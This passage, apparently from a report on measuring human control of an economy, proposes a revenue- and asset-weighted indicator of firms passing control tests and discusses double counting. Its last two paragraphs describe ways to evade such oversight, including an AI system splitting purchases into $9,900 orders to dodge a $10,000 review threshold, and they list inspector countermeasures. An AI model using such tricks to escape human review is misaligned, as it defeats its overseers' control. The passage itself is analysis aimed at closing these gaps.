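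### An indicator for the whole economy

Results from many firms could be combined into an indicator of how much of an economy humans effectively control. The simplest version is

revenue of the firms that pass the tests ÷ revenue of all firms.

A firm should have to pass all four tests to count as human-controlled. If the scores were averaged, a firm with excellent logs, systems that follow instructions and a cheap replacement would score 75 per cent even if no one could stop an action in progress.

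Weighting by revenue stops thousands of tiny firms from outweighing a few large ones, but the choice of weight can change the answer. Suppose an economy has only three firms:

| Firm | Result | Revenue | Assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Passes | $800 million | $500 million |
| Investment firm | Fails | $150 million | $4,400 million |
| Operator | Not tested | $50 million | $100 million |

Humans effectively control firms that earn 80 per cent of this economy's revenue but hold only 10 per cent of its assets. Statisticians should publish both figures, because revenue shows how much trade is involved and assets show how much wealth. They should also report untested firms separately, which here account for 5 per cent of revenue and 2 per cent of assets. If they left those firms out, the indicator could improve simply because the worst firms refused to take part.

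Ownership chains can also inflate the totals, much as circular shareholdings inflated some of the network measures described earlier. Holding's main asset is its stake in Middle, whose main asset is its stake in Operator, so adding up all three companies' assets would count part of Operator three times. Counting only the assets each company uses in its own business would be better. Revenue can also be counted more than once when companies in a group sell to one another, and subtracting what each company buys from other companies would correct for that.

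If the indicator affected regulation or taxes, firms would have a reason to manipulate it. For example, if a person had to review any purchase above $10,000, an AI system could place eleven orders of $9,900 and spend $108,900 without review. A group could book its sales through a subsidiary that passes the tests while another company's AI systems make the decisions. A firm could also hire someone to approve every proposal, or rehearse for a drill whose date it knew in advance.

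Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to look for ways around limits on AI, and to try harder the more those limits cost them. An outside inspector could make this harder by choosing the dates of drills, planting errors without warning the reviewers, and adding up orders to the same supplier. The inspector should also get bank statements directly from the bank.
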